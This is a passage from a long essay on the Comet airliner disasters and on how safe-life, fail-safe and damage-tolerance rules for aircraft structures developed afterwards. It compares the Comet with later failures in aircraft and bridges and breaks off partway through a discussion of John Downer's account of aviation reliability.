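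Knowledge from abroad may also have spread slowly. Walter Tye, the Board's chief technical officer, did not mention the Australian work in a lecture on airframe fatigue published in May 1955, and Coombes wrote his letter to correct the omission in print. Tye may have known about the work and left it out.

### Four kinds of unforeseen failure

Calling a failure unforeseen can mean several things. Science may not know the phenomenon at all. Engineers may know it but not expect it in a particular place. They may consider the risk and dismiss it because of a misleading test. Or they may know the risk and ignore it, in which case only the victims are surprised. Each situation calls for different precautions:

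| Situation | Theory | Testing | Caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science does not know the phenomenon | offers no warning | can reveal it, if the test closely imitates a full life in service | limits the harm, for example by keeping the first fleet small |
| Engineers know the phenomenon but do not expect it in that place | can reveal it, if someone checks every part against every known failure mode | helps once someone has decided to test that part | provides a margin, but perhaps against the wrong danger |
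| A misleading test makes a known risk look small | can show why the result may be too favourable | needs realistic specimens, and more than one | keeps the margin large until other evidence agrees |
| People know the risk and ignore it | adds little | adds little | requires someone with the power to stop them |

The Comet belongs in the second row until the middle of 1952. It does not belong in the first, because fatigue in aluminium aircraft was already well known. De Havilland guarded against fatigue in the wing and against weakness in the cabin, and assumed that a cabin strong enough to hold twice its working pressure (2P) would also last. The extra strength was a precaution against a failure mode other than fatigue. Someone who had asked how high the stress in each part was, and how often the load would return, might have questioned that assumption.

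From the summer of 1953 the Comet belongs in the third row. By then Harper and his colleagues had considered cabin fatigue and tested for it, and the result convinced them that they had an ample margin. More awareness of fatigue would not have helped much at this stage. They needed either a specimen that had not been preloaded or a reason to distrust a single result. Harper had such a reason, because he knew that preloading might affect the result, but he trusted the margin.

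There is no evidence that de Havilland belongs in the fourth row. The return to service after Elba comes closest, because the advisers knew they had not found the cause and accepted the risk that it was still there. But they believed the 1953 test had ruled out a danger in the cabin, so they were not ignoring a known one.

The new operating conditions made the failure harder to foresee, mainly because they raised the stress in a part that engineers had not learned to suspect. Finding the problem required no new science. The cabin in the Farnborough tank burst less than ten weeks after Hall decided on the test, and its simulated flights took about 150 hours of pumping. To run the same test before May 1952, de Havilland would have had to give up an expensive cabin, with no accident to justify the cost. An unused cabin would have taken longer to test, but at the same rate 10,000 cycles would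 take about five weeks of continuous pumping.

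## How the rules for aircraft structures changed

De Havilland promised a stronger Comet before the court had reached its verdict. On 23 November 1954, the day before the hearings ended, the company's counsel handed in a statement that the Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation printed with the court's report. The company said it would use thicker metal in the cabin and redesign the windows and other openings. This would lower the general stress enough that rivet holes and accidental cracks would no longer be dangerous. It would also approve repairs to cracks only if the repaired part would be as strong, and last as long, as one that had never cracked.

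The Air Registration Board had announced its own plans eleven days earlier. Makers would have to put complete pressure cabins through tank tests like Farnborough's, at least "until knowledge of the fatigue problem has become much more exact". They would also have to supply at least two airframes of each new type, one for static tests and one for fatigue tests.

The court endorsed both sets of plans and recommended that engineers use strain gauges widely in cabin tests to check and correct their calculations. It accepted that nobody could afford to test enough cabins to measure properly how much their fatigue lives varied. Designers therefore had to keep the stress low enough for even a poor cabin to last.

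The tank test became part of the British rules on 1 July 1956. According to the FAA, the revised rule called for repeated loading of a complete cabin "which has not been used previously for strength test work". This ruled out preloaded specimens like the one de Havilland had been misled by.

The Comet returned to airline service in 1958 as the Comet 4, with a stronger cabin and oval windows. BOAC started the first transatlantic jet service with it on 4 October, but Pan American followed with the Boeing 707 three weeks later. De Havilland had lost most of its lead during the four years the Comet was out of airline service.

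### Safe life

The Comet 1 was a safe-life design. This method assumes that a structure leaves the factory without significant flaws and will not crack during a set number of flights or hours. Designers estimate the stress from each kind of load and use test results to find how many loads of that size the part can bear. They then use Miner's rule to add up the fractions of the part's life that the different loads use. For example, a wing might be able to survive 100,000 gusts of one strength or 1,000 of a greater strength. If it meets 20,000 of the weaker gusts and 300 of the stronger ones, it has used 20 per cent of its life on the weaker gusts and 30 per cent on the stronger, leaving half.

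To allow for scatter, designers divide the estimated life by a safety factor. After the B-47 bomber losses of 1958, the US Air Force chose a factor of four, so a wing that had survived 12,000 hours in a fatigue test could fly for 3,000. Mechanics had to count the flight hours and retire the wing on time, but safety did not depend on anyone finding a crack.

The method fails when the aircraft in service differ from the one in the test. Tiffany, Gallagher and Babish (2010), in *Threats to Aircraft Structural Safety*, a report for the US Air Force, give several examples, which the table sets beside the Comet:

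| Aircraft | Life reached in fatigue test | Life at failure in service | Where the crack began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comet 1 (Elba) | 18,000 cycles | 1,290 flights | probably a bolt hole |
| Northrop F-5 fighter | 16,000 hours | 1,900 hours | a tool mark in the wing |
| Boeing KC-135 tanker | 55,000 hours | 28 cases between 1,800 and 17,000 hours | badly made fastener holes |
| General Dynamics F-111 | 40,000 hours | about 105 hours | a flaw in a steel forging |

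A factor of four would not have prevented the earliest failure in any row. A larger factor would have helped with some of them, but it would also have forced operators to scrap thousands of sound parts. Designers still use safe life for landing gear because, as Wanhill and colleagues explain, it is one of the main parts of an airliner that cannot easily be made fail-safe.

### Fail-safe

In a fail-safe design, engineers assume that a part will eventually break and design the rest of the structure to carry the load. They calculate the structure's residual strength, meaning the load it can still bear without that part. Inspectors look for damage large enough to see, such as a broken frame or a long crack in the skin, so the structure has to survive with that damage until the next inspection.

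Boeing and Douglas were developing their first jet airliners when the Comets crashed. Methods for calculating how a crack would spread were still immature, so the companies cut into real fuselages. Boeing dropped blades through pressurised sections of the 707 about 30 times and changed the structure until the cracks stopped. The longest crack stopped at 43.6 inches. Douglas fired a 15-inch blade from a nitrogen gun into a complete DC-8 fuselage at six places. In one test the blade cut the skin, a frame and a stringer. The crack spread across two bays (the spaces between neighbouring frames) and then turned. A flap of skin opened and let the pressure out safely.

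The Comet had no such protection against spreading cracks, as the long tears in G-ALYR showed. When a frame broke in an Aer Lingus 707 in 1970, a 40-inch crack opened in the skin but stopped, and the aircraft survived.

Tiffany and colleagues believe fail-safe design improved the structural safety of airliners more than any other change, and they credit it largely to the Comet. They also say the large American manufacturers chose it in the early 1950s, and that the Martin 2-0-2 crash of 1948 contributed to its adoption. The Comet may therefore have sped up a change that had already begun. American rules let manufacturers choose between a fail-safe structure and one they could show would not fail catastrophically from fatigue during its service life.

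### The F-111 and the assumption that cracks exist

On 22 December 1969 an American F-111 fighter-bomber that had entered service about a year earlier lost its left wing on a low-level training flight. According to Wanhill and colleagues, the pilot was pulling about 3.5 g, less than half the design limit. Investigators found a flaw measuring 23.4 by 5.9 mm in the steel fitting on which the wing pivoted. The flaw dated from manufacture, but inspectors had missed it, and it had grown only a little in service before the steel snapped.

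A study of 12 U.S. Air Force fleets in the late 1960s had found that more than 56 per cent of fatigue cracks started from defects in the material or the manufacturing, so the Air Force had reason to see the accident as part of a wider problem. Early cracking in the wings of the C-5A transport added to the concern. The Air Force stopped assuming that structures were flawless and adopted damage tolerance, in which designers assume that a new aircraft already has cracks in the worst places. The U.S. Air Force's *Revised Damage Tolerance Requirements and Determination of Fail-Safety Life Limits* (2011) dates the first formal requirements to July 1974.

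For a structure that relied on slow crack growth, designers had to assume a crack of 0.05 in (1.27 mm) at the edge of a fastener hole. This represented the range of possible drilling defects, including burrs, scratches and misplaced holes. Designers then calculated how fast the crack would grow, to show that it would not cause failure within two inspection periods if inspectors could reach the part, or within two design lifetimes if they could not. Civil authorities do not accept the two-lifetime option as damage tolerance and treat such parts as safe-life.

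The F-111 itself needed a different remedy because its high-strength steel could break from flaws too small for inspectors to find reliably. The Air Force cooled each aircraft to −40 °C, which made the steel more brittle, and then put the aircraft under heavy load. An aircraft that survived could contain only flaws below a known size, and engineers could calculate how long a flaw of that size would take to become dangerous. The Air Force repeated the test every 1,500 flying hours at first and later every 3,000.

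BOAC checked the Comet cabin at 11 lb per square inch on the same principle, but without any knowledge of how cracks grew, nobody could say for how many flights passing the check remained valid.

### Working out an inspection interval

The interval between inspections depends mainly on how many flights a crack takes to grow from the shortest length inspectors can reliably find to the length at which the part breaks. If inspectors check the part twice in that period, they have a second chance to find a crack they missed.

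The crack in the Elba aircraft provides an example. Suppose that inspectors had an instrument that could reliably find a crack of 6.35 mm (a quarter of an inch), and that the cabin would burst at 165 mm. Withey's growth law, fitted to the calculated life of 1,272 flights, gives the number of flights left for a crack of length a in millimetres:

flights left = 2,340 × (1/a^1.5 − 1/165^1.5)

For a crack of 6.35 mm, this comes to 2,340 × (0.0625 − 0.0005), or about 145 flights. Half of that is 72. If the stress were half as high, the crack would grow 32 times as slowly and could reach four times the length before the skin tore:

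| | Stress in Withey's calculation | Half that stress |
|---|---|---|
| Length at which the skin tears | 165 mm | 660 mm |
| Flights from 6.35 mm to tearing | 145 | about 4,700 |
| Flights between inspections | 72 | about 2,300 |
| Inspections in 10,000 flights | about 140 | 4 |

No airline could have run the Comet 1 on the first schedule, which required a search for hidden cracks about every 200 flying hours, but the second schedule would have been practical. Inspections are useful only if cracks grow slowly, so damage tolerance still requires low stress in the structure.

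The second inspection helps less if it is likely to miss the same cracks as the first. If inspectors find nine cracks in ten each time and their mistakes are independent, they miss only one crack in a hundred both times. But if a crack is in an awkward place, the second inspector may miss it for the same reason as the first. Tiffany and colleagues also report concern that inspectors become complacent after many searches that find nothing. They call it a gross oversimplification to say that the Air Force's rule sets inspections at half the time a standard flaw takes to cause failure. For example, some titanium castings in the F-22 fighter could contain flaws much larger than the standard ones.

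### Lusaka, 1977

Airliners kept their fail-safe structures, which mostly worked well. But on 14 May 1977, a Dan-Air Boeing 707 freighter lost the right half of its horizontal tail while approaching Lusaka, Zambia. It dived into the ground from about 800 ft, killing all six people on board.

The FAA's *Boeing 707-300* traces the accident to changes Boeing made to strengthen the tail. In earlier 707s, the rear spar of the tail had two main load-carrying members, called chords. Boeing's tests had shown that the tail could survive if the upper chord failed. The 707-300 had a larger tail, so the designers added a third chord and relied on calculations and the old tests to show that the new design was also fail-safe. When flight tests revealed that the new tail twisted too easily, they replaced part of its aluminium skin with steel. The stiffer steel put more load on the fasteners along the rear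 spar, and a crack started at the eleventh fastener hole, where nobody had expected one.

Investigators estimated that the crack took about 7,200 flights to break the upper chord. The rest of the spar could not hold for long after that. Engineers later cut the upper chord of another 707-300 tail and loaded the tail until the spar broke, at about the load they thought the Dan-Air aircraft's tail had been carrying. Inspectors found cracks in the same part on 38 of the 521 aircraft in service.

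AIB (2022), a copy of the findings of Britain's Accidents Investigation Branch, records that nobody had fatigue-tested the 707-300's tail before British and American regulators approved it. The recommended inspections would probably have revealed a completely broken chord but could not detect a partial crack, so by the time inspectors could have seen the damage, the tail was already close to coming off.

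A better inspection method could have found the crack earlier. For about 3,500 of the 7,200 flights over which it grew, the crack was spreading across the exposed surface of the chord, so inspections every 1,750 flights would have satisfied the two-chances rule. After the accident, the FAA required airlines to look for cracks with more sensitive methods and to repeat the inspection every 375 flights.

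On 1 December 1978 the FAA changed its rules to require makers of new airliners to analyse how cracks would grow and base inspections on the results. Another supposedly fail-safe aircraft, an Avro 748, had lost a wing in Argentina in 1976, killing 34 people, and that accident also influenced the change. But according to Tiffany and colleagues, the new rule mistakenly left out the explicit requirement for fail-safe design. In 2010 they still wanted the FAA to restore it, because the ability to survive a broken part also protects an aircraft against damage that no crack calculation covers, such as damage from pieces of a burst engine.

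### Aloha Airlines, 1988

On 28 April 1988 an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 was levelling off at 24,000 ft on a flight from Hilo to Honolulu when about 18 ft of its upper fuselage tore away. According to the FAA's *Boeing 737-200*, the airflow swept a flight attendant out of the aircraft, and eight other people suffered serious injuries. The captain landed on Maui with the remaining 94 people on board.

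Boeing had designed the fuselage so that its frames, and metal straps fixed to the skin, would stop a crack. The designers had assumed one long crack in otherwise sound metal. On this aircraft, however, small cracks had formed at many neighbouring rivet holes in the same joint. When some of these cracks joined, the rest left too little sound metal ahead to stop the tear. Engineers call this widespread fatigue damage. Tiffany and colleagues cite Boeing tests from 1991 in which cracks of only 0.02 to 0.04 in at the rivet holes reduced the strength of a damaged panel by 20 to 30 per cent.

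The joint's designers had intended glue to carry much of the load between the overlapping sheets of skin, but moisture had got in and loosened the glue. The load passed to the rivets, whose countersunk holes had knife edges like those at the suspected bolt hole in the Elba aircraft. The 737 had also made 89,680 flights, although Boeing had designed it for 75,000. Boeing had warned airlines about the glue since 1972, and the FAA had ordered inspections in 1987. The American accident investigators blamed Aloha's maintenance programme for failing to find the damage.

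The rules changed slowly. The FAA's *Fatigue Evaluation of Structure*, published on 31 March 1998, required makers of new designs to show by full-scale fatigue tests that such damage would not occur within an aircraft's planned life. *Crackdown on Fatigue* (Werfelman, 2011) describes a further rule for older aircraft, which took effect on 14 January 2011, almost 23 years after the accident. It gave makers up to five years to develop inspection programmes, and airlines up to six more to carry them out.

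The 2011 rule also required makers to set a limit of validity, the number of flights or hours for which tests and analysis support the maintenance programme. The FAA's reason, quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation, was that widespread fatigue damage becomes "certain if the airplane is operated long enough". Wanhill and colleagues consider the limit to be in effect a safe life. Regulators, who had moved away from fixed lives because a single crack could appear too early, returned to them out of concern that inspectors might face too many cracks at once in an old aircraft.

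### The Comet and the flight recorder

The Comet crashes were only partly responsible for the invention of the flight recorder, though people often credit them with it. David Warren, a scientist at Australia's Aeronautical Research Laboratories, took part in discussions of the crashes and in 1954 proposed a device to record the crew's voices and instrument readings. But the French engineer François Hussenot had developed a recorder that used photographic film before the Second World War. The British court did not recommend recorders.

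A recorder on the Elba aircraft could have shown investigators sooner that the flight was normal until the cabin burst, though not where the cabin was cracked. At Lusaka, the cockpit recording captured the sound of the tail breaking 24 seconds after the crew selected landing flap, when the load on the tail was high. Investigators also had the tail, which lay 200 metres from the rest of the wreckage.

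### Why aviation could learn from its failures

The two Comet crashes of 1954 killed 56 people. By April of that year the type had made roughly 8,800 flights, if its flights averaged the same length as those of the aircraft lost near Elba. If fatigue destroyed both aircraft, that is one loss in about 4,400 flights. The US Air Force now regards a risk of catastrophic structural failure above one in 100,000 flights as unacceptable, and aims for one in ten million. In recent years airliners have had well under one fatal accident of any kind per million flights. The structural rules account for only part of that improvement, because much of it came from better engines, navigation and training.

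Several circumstances helped engineers learn from the Comet. Each accident destroyed only one aircraft, so investigators could put another in a tank and reproduce the failure. BOAC could also stop flying Comets immediately, because it had other airliners and its passengers had other ways to travel. The US Air Force could not ground its B-47s as easily, because they carried much of its nuclear force. In 1958 it kept the bombers flying under limits on weight, speed and manoeuvres while mechanics repaired more than 1,600 of them.

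The court also heard evidence in public, and anyone designing a rival aircraft could read its report, including the stress measurements and de Havilland's plans for a stronger cabin. Later airliners were similar enough for many of the lessons to apply to them. But publication did not ensure that everyone acted on the lessons. The Air Force did not act in time to save the B-47s, and Boeing relied on tests of an older tail for the 707-300 despite its thorough fuselage tests.

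Most of the rules addressed a kind of failure that had already killed people, though sometimes there had been an earlier warning. Less than a year before the Aloha accident, Swift, the engineer who later analysed the Comet's structure, described the danger of many small cracks in a fuselage joint. That left too little time to make new rules before the accident, but enough to carry out the inspections that Boeing and the FAA had already called for.

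Investigators also had some luck, because the Elba aircraft sank in shallower water than the Naples aircraft. Otherwise, the court would have had the tank test but no roof panel, and Tye's doubts about fatigue would have been much harder to answer.

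## Other failures that came with new kinds of aircraft and bridges

Many new airliners had serious trouble in their first years. *The Comet Inquiry* points out that airlines had to stop flying the Douglas DC-6 early in its career because overflowing fuel caused fires in the air. The Comet's cabin failed in a more specific way, when de Havilland moved to new conditions and a process that engineers already understood destroyed a part they had not suspected. Several other aircraft failed in a similar way, and the Comet itself had already done so on the runway, with a different problem, before any cabin burst.

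### The Comet's take-off accidents

On the evening of 26 October 1952, a BOAC Comet failed to take off from Rome in darkness and rain. According to an account of the British investigation in Aviation Safety Digest (1953), the captain, Harry Foote, raised the nose wheel at about 80 knots and lifted off at 112. One wing dropped, the aircraft shuddered, and it did not gain speed. Foote thought the engines had lost power and closed the throttles. The Comet hit a mound of earth, lost its main wheels and slid for 270 yards. Two passengers had minor injuries.

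The engines had worked normally. Foote had raised the nose too far and the wing had partly stalled. Air no longer flowed smoothly over it, so it produced less lift and much more drag. Tests by de Havilland showed that the Comet took off well with its fuselage at 6° nose-up, but that the wing partly stalled at 9°. The tail did not touch the runway until about 11.5°, so a pilot could go well past 9° without feeling it scrape. The investigators still blamed the accident on the captain's "error of judgment". Their account gives no date for the tests, so de Havilland may have made them only after the accident.

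BOAC moved Foote to propeller freighters. Peter Duffey, who had been in the crew that flew the same Comet out from Britain, told Flight Safety Australia's *Reprise* almost 70 years later that the design was to blame. The attitude indicator had no markings to show how far the nose was up, and pilots could not see the horizon through the windows once the nose rose. The controls also felt equally light at every speed.

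On 3 March 1953 a Canadian Pacific Comet on its delivery flight crashed on take-off at Karachi. All 11 people on board died, according to the Aviation Safety Network's *Runway excursion Accident de Havilland DH-106 Comet 1A CF-CUN*. De Havilland's chief test pilot had briefed the captain on the Rome accident, but the captain had never taken off at night in a fully loaded Comet. Australian Aviation's *Profile* says the investigation after the two accidents found that a Comet would not reach flying speed if the pilot held the nose too high. De Havilland then gave the wing a drooped front edge.

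BOAC also told its pilots to keep the nose wheel on the runway for longer, which Duffey called "a safe solution". An airline only had to tell its crews to take this precaution. Other airlines might have done so before the Karachi accident if the investigators had treated the Rome accident as a problem with the aircraft. According to Duffey, certification tests have since included take-offs with the nose raised too far.

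### Whirl flutter in the Lockheed Electra

The Lockheed Electra entered service in January 1959 with turboprop engines, in which a turbine drives a propeller. Its development included 60,000 hours of wind-tunnel tests, according to the World Airline Historical Society's *The Electra Enigma*. Within 15 months of the Electra entering service, two of the aircraft had lost a wing in flight. The Civil Aeronautics Board's *Aircraft Accident Report, Braniff Airways, Inc., Lockheed Electra, N 9705C* (1961) covers the first, which broke up over Texas in September 1959 with 34 people on board. The second crashed in Indiana the following March. The Board's *Aircraft Accident Report, Northwest Airlines Lockheed Electra, N 121US* (1961) gives the death toll as 63.

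The trouble probably began with hard landings. The FAA's *Lockheed L-188 Electra* explains that pilots of older airliners cut the power well above the runway and glided down. Cutting the power in an Electra made the large propellers act as brakes and stopped them from blowing fast air over the wing, so the aircraft dropped. A hard landing could break one of the five mounts that held each engine. Nobody could see the break during a normal inspection because the engine did not sag.

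A spinning propeller behaves like a gyroscope. When a gust tips it upwards, it also swings sideways, and its hub starts to move in a circle. At low airspeeds the circle shrinks and the motion dies out. Above a critical airspeed, air forces on the blades make the circle grow until something breaks. Engineers call this whirl flutter. Reed, in *Propeller-Rotor Whirl Flutter*, a NASA review from the 1960s, calculated that in one wind-tunnel model it would begin when:

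propeller speed / natural frequency of the engine on its mount = 2.9

The model's propeller turned freely in the wind, so it spun at a rate proportional to the airspeed. The engine's natural frequency, the rate at which it would rock if pushed, rises with the square root of the mount's stiffness. The critical airspeed therefore does too, so a mount with a quarter of its original stiffness would allow flutter at half the original airspeed. The figure of 2.9 applies only to that model, but the relation shows how a hidden break in the mount could allow flutter at cruising speed.

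A weaker mount also brought the whirl's frequency closer to the wing's, and the wing began to shake with the engine. The Board estimated that the engines and wing broke apart within six to ten seconds in the Indiana accident. The aircraft had probably flown into severe turbulence.

Taylor and Browne had worked out the mathematics of whirl flutter in 1938. Reed calls its return to attention in 1960 a "rediscovery" because it had not been a practical problem in the meantime. Lockheed made more than 7,000 calculations for the Electra without considering whirl flutter. Wind-tunnel tests after the accidents showed that an undamaged Electra had an adequate margin against it, so even a careful test of an undamaged aircraft would have suggested that the design was safe.

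Experience with older aircraft had already misled engineers about the Electra's propellers. During certification they measured vibration only on the inner two, because these had been more critical in the past. When Lockheed sought approval for another make of propeller, engineers also measured an outer one and found that the stress on it was higher and exceeded the acceptable level. The wing was twisting more at speed than they had expected. Lockheed tilted the engine housings up by 3°, which solved the propeller stress problem but did not lead anyone to study broken mounts.

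The FAA let the Electras keep flying but reduced their maximum normal cruising speed from 324 knots to 275, and then to 225, within eight days of the second crash. Lockheed re-examined the design with help from NASA, Boeing and Douglas. They found that the designers had left out significant loads on the wing ribs and had misjudged how the outer engines moved in turbulence. Lockheed strengthened the wings and the engine mounts, and whirl flutter has not destroyed an Electra since. In 1964, new American rules required designers to show that an airliner would remain free of flutter after a failure in an engine mount.

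### The deep stall of the One-Eleven

The BAC One-Eleven was a short-range British jet with swept wings, engines at the back of the fuselage and a tailplane on top of the fin. On 22 October 1963 the prototype made its 53rd test flight, to investigate how it stalled. According to the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives, the crew completed four stalls safely. During the fifth, the elevators, the hinged surfaces that raise or lower the nose, floated fully upwards although the pilot was pushing hard on the control column. The aircraft sank almost level at about 180 ft per second. Full power only raised the nose further. All seven crew members died.

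A pilot recovers from a stall by using the tail to push the nose down. Taylor and Ray (1965), in *A Systematic Study of the Factors Contributing to Post-Stall Longitudinal Stability*, used wind-tunnel models to find out why this can fail. When the wing of an aircraft like the One-Eleven stalls and the nose rises, the tail enters the slow, disturbed air behind the wing and engines. With the wing at 35° to the oncoming air, a tail level with the wing kept about 70 per cent of its normal effectiveness, but one on top of the fin kept only about 30 per cent. The aircraft could settle into a deep stall, a steep angle from which the controls were too weak to recover it.

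Hush-Kit's *T-time* (2020) attributes the earlier loss of a Gloster Javelin fighter, in June 1953, to the same condition. But Flying's *Deep Stall Aerodynamics* says that people understood little about its causes before the One-Eleven crashed. Taylor and Ray explain that earlier research had concentrated on aircraft up to the point of stalling, although a summary of that research had pointed out that a high tail must eventually enter the wake. Researchers had good data on the conditions in which pilots were supposed to fly, but much less on flight just beyond the stall.

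A post in an aviation forum, *One-Eleven crashes*, lists the remedies as powered elevators, a modified front edge to the wing and a "stick pusher", which moves the control column forward before the aircraft stalls. Kitplanes' *Build, Test, Refine and Fix* reports that after the accident, designers at Douglas, a competitor, went back to their data and realised that their DC-9, which had not yet flown, could be vulnerable too.

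Of these cases, the One-Eleven is the strongest argument for testing, because the test programme found the danger before any airline passenger flew in the aircraft. Deep stalls still caused crashes after the danger was known, including those of a British Trident on a test flight in 1966 and a Russian Tupolev Tu-154 airliner over Ukraine in 2006.

### The Boeing 787's batteries

The Boeing 787 used large lithium-ion batteries, which store more energy for their weight than older types. On 7 January 2013 one caught fire in a Japan Airlines 787 parked at Boston. Nine days later a second battery failed on an All Nippon Airways flight in Japan, and the plane made an emergency landing. Nobody died in either incident. Flying's *NTSB Cites ‘Thermal Runaway’ in Boeing 787 Battery Fire* reports that the FAA then grounded all 50 aircraft in operation.

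In Boston, one of the battery's eight cells short-circuited internally and began to heat itself uncontrollably, a process called thermal runaway. The heat spread to the other cells. Scientific American's *How Lithium Ion Batteries Grounded the Dreamliner* reports that investigators suspected a manufacturing defect, though fire had destroyed much of the evidence.

Both Boeing and the FAA had considered battery fires. In 2007 the FAA set special conditions for the 787 that required the batteries to prevent uncontrolled heating. But according to the Flight Safety Foundation, representatives of both organisations testified that they had believed only overcharging could cause it. Boeing built in four layers of protection against overcharging, but assumed that an internal short circuit would not start a fire or affect other cells. Laptop batteries of the same general kind had already caught fire,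 and manufacturers had recalled millions of them in 2006.

*Boeing 787 Battery Fire*, by the American accident investigators, the NTSB, attributes the incident to Boeing's failure to design for the worst effects of a short circuit and to the FAA's failure to notice. AIN's *NTSB Cites Deficient Safety Assessment by Boeing in 787 Fire* (2014) adds that Boeing had given no engineering justification for its assumption and had not considered what would happen if it was wrong. Boeing had predicted less than one smoke incident in 10 million flight hours, but the fleet had two in under 100,000, at least 200 times the predicted rate.

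Boeing separated the cells with better insulation and enclosed the battery in a steel box that vented smoke outside the aircraft. The company could not be sure of preventing every short circuit, so it made the aircraft able to survive one. In January 2014 a cell overheated in a 787 parked at Tokyo's Narita airport, and the damage stayed inside the box.

### A modified old design: the Boeing 737 MAX

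The 737 MAX, by contrast, was the latest version of an aircraft that had been in service since 1968. One crashed in October 2018 and another in March 2019, killing 346 people in total.

The MAX had larger engines, mounted further forward, which made the nose rise more readily at steep angles. Boeing added software called MCAS, which adjusted the tail to push the nose down, so that the aircraft would handle like earlier 737s. MCAS relied on a single sensor that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. On both flights the sensor gave a falsely high reading, and MCAS kept pushing the nose down until the pilots lost control. Boeing had not described MCAS in the pilots' manuals.

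Boeing first intended MCAS for high speeds and let it move the tail by 0.6° at a time. Later in development, it extended the system to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5°. A congressional investigation in 2020 found that a Boeing engineer had asked in 2015 whether the failure of a single sensor could cause trouble. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that without a fix there might be about 15 more over the life of the fleet, but it let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. The second crash came less than five months after the first. The revised MCAS compares two sensors and pushes the nose down only once each time it detects a steep angle.

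The MAX had software that could repeatedly move the tail based on data from one sensor. This introduced a failure mode that older 737s did not have, so engineers could learn little about it from fifty years of experience with those aircraft. The MAX still looked like a small step because most of the aircraft was familiar.

### Bridges that grew a little at a time

In 1977 the British engineers Paul Sibly and Alastair Walker published a study of bridge collapses, *Structural Accidents and Their Causes*. They argued that major failures often came late in the history of a type of bridge. Engineers began cautiously with a new form, and after it worked, later designers made it longer or lighter. Eventually an effect too small to matter in the early bridges caused one to collapse. Henry Petroski took up the argument in *Design Paradigms* (1994) and elsewhere.

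| Bridge | Year of collapse | Type | Main cause | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dee, England | 1847 | iron girders strengthened with tie rods | disputed; Sibly and Walker suggested sideways buckling | 5 |
| Tay, Scotland | 1879 | iron trusses on tall piers | wind, with poor ironwork | about 75 |
| Quebec, Canada | 1907 | steel cantilever | buckling under its own weight | 75 |
| Tacoma Narrows, United States | 1940 | suspension | twisting in the wind | none |
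| Milford Haven, Wales | 1970 | steel box girder | buckling of thin plates during construction | 4 |

Buckling shows how this can happen. A short, thick column fails when the load crushes the material. A long, slender one bends sideways and collapses under a smaller load, given by a formula that Leonhard Euler derived in the 18th century:

buckling load = π² × E × I / L²

Here E is the stiffness of the material, I depends on the size and shape of the column's cross-section, and L is its length. If a designer lengthens a column by 10 per cent and changes nothing else, the buckling load falls by about 17 per cent. Lengthening it by 40 per cent roughly halves the buckling load. The load needed to crush the material stays the same, so a series of modest extensions can change the main danger from crushing to buckling.

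At Quebec, the designers lengthened the main span from 1,600 to 1,800 ft without properly recalculating the weight. At Tacoma Narrows, the designers followed a fashion for shallower, more flexible decks. Nineteenth-century engineers had seen wind destroy light suspension bridges, but by the 1930s success had led their successors to largely stop worrying about it.

Petroski also noticed that the collapses came about 30 years apart, and suggested that it might take a generation for engineers to forget why a design had once needed caution. He expected another failure around 2000. In June 2000, London's Millennium footbridge swayed so much under its first crowds that its owners closed it within days, though nobody was hurt. The bridge had an unusually shallow suspension system, and walkers had unconsciously fallen into step with its movement.

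The 30-year cycle is the weakest part of the argument. It rests on a few bridges that Sibly, Walker and Petroski chose because they had failed, and other serious collapses do not fit it. The Silver Bridge between West Virginia and Ohio fell in 1967, killing 46 people, many more than died at Milford Haven. The Tay Bridge also had enough bad castings to make it a poor example of a sound design taken too far. But gradual changes can take a sound design too far even if failures do not follow a 30-year cycle, and this applies to aircraft as well. Boeing made such gradual changes to the tail of the 707-300 before the Lusaka crash.

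### Changes that brought no comparable disaster

Famous failures have followed both large and small changes, but these examples do not show how often such changes go wrong. Finding that out would require listing the changes first, without regard to what followed, and then counting the failures.

Even a fair count of disasters could make minor changes look more dangerous than major ones. Suppose an industry makes 20 major changes and 1,000 minor ones, and that one in five major changes leads to disaster, but only one in 100 minor changes does. The minor changes would cause ten disasters and the major ones four, even though each major change was 20 times as likely to lead to disaster.

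Some large changes went well. The Boeing 707 entered service in 1958 with a working pressure close to the Comet's, and no 707 is known to have crashed because fatigue burst its cabin. But Boeing had the Comet report and had tested its fuselage with falling blades. The 707 shows that a second maker could work safely in the new conditions after the first had failed, but it is weaker evidence about what happens to the first.

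Fly-by-wire controls, in which computers pass the pilot's commands to the control surfaces, are a better candidate. The Airbus A320 brought them into wide airline use in 1988. Three A320s crashed in its first four years, killing 182 people, but the official investigations did not find that the flight controls had failed. In the crash near Strasbourg in 1992, the pilots probably set the autopilot to descend at 3,300 ft a minute when they meant an angle of 3.3°, because the same dial set both. Fly-by-wire can therefore be called a success, unless the change is defined as a new computerised cockpit, in which case Strasbourg counts against it. In 2008, computers on a Qantas A330 responded to false sensor data by pitching the nose down sharply, injuring more than 100 people, though the crew landed safely.

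Engineers had also introduced fly-by-wire in stages. Concorde used an electrical system with a mechanical backup, and NASA and the military flew computer-controlled aircraft for years before the A320. The Comet's designers had no such intermediate step before building a thin-skinned cabin to fly at 35,000 ft.

The 787 belongs on both lists. Its fuselage, mostly carbon fibre, was a much bigger departure from earlier airliners than its batteries were, but it has not failed in flight since the aircraft entered service in 2011. The type's first fatal crash, in India in 2025, followed a loss of fuel to both engines. The size of a design change is therefore a poor predictor of whether it will cause problems. Boeing and the FAA probably gave the fuselage more attention than the batteries because it was obviously new and its failure would obviously be fatal.

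These cases suggest that the Comet's kind of failure recurs. Whirl flutter, like metal fatigue, was a known phenomenon that nobody had looked for in the right place, and Boeing relied on a false assumption about battery fires, as de Havilland had about cabin fatigue. We cannot conclude from these cases that most new designs fail this way, and the successes make that unlikely.

### Downer's account of reliable aircraft

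Airliners became very safe, which is puzzling if tests miss dangers like these. John Downer, who studies science and technology at the University of Bristol, offers an explanation in his book *Rational Accidents* and a shorter version in *What Boeing’s Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*.

Downer argues that extreme reliability requires engineers to anticipate much rarer events than ordinary reliability does. To build a system that fails no more than once in 10,000 hours, they have to understand everything that might plausibly happen to it in that time. For one failure in 100,000 hours, they have to allow for conditions that are ten times as rare. Downer says critical systems in modern airliners fail less than once in a billion hours. Their designers would need to have foreseen extremely unusual combinations of events, and no test or model reproduces the world exactly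 enough for that.

A calculation shows the scale of the problem. If failures occur at random, on average once in T hours, the chance that a test of t hours passes without one is:

chance of no failure = e^(−t/T)

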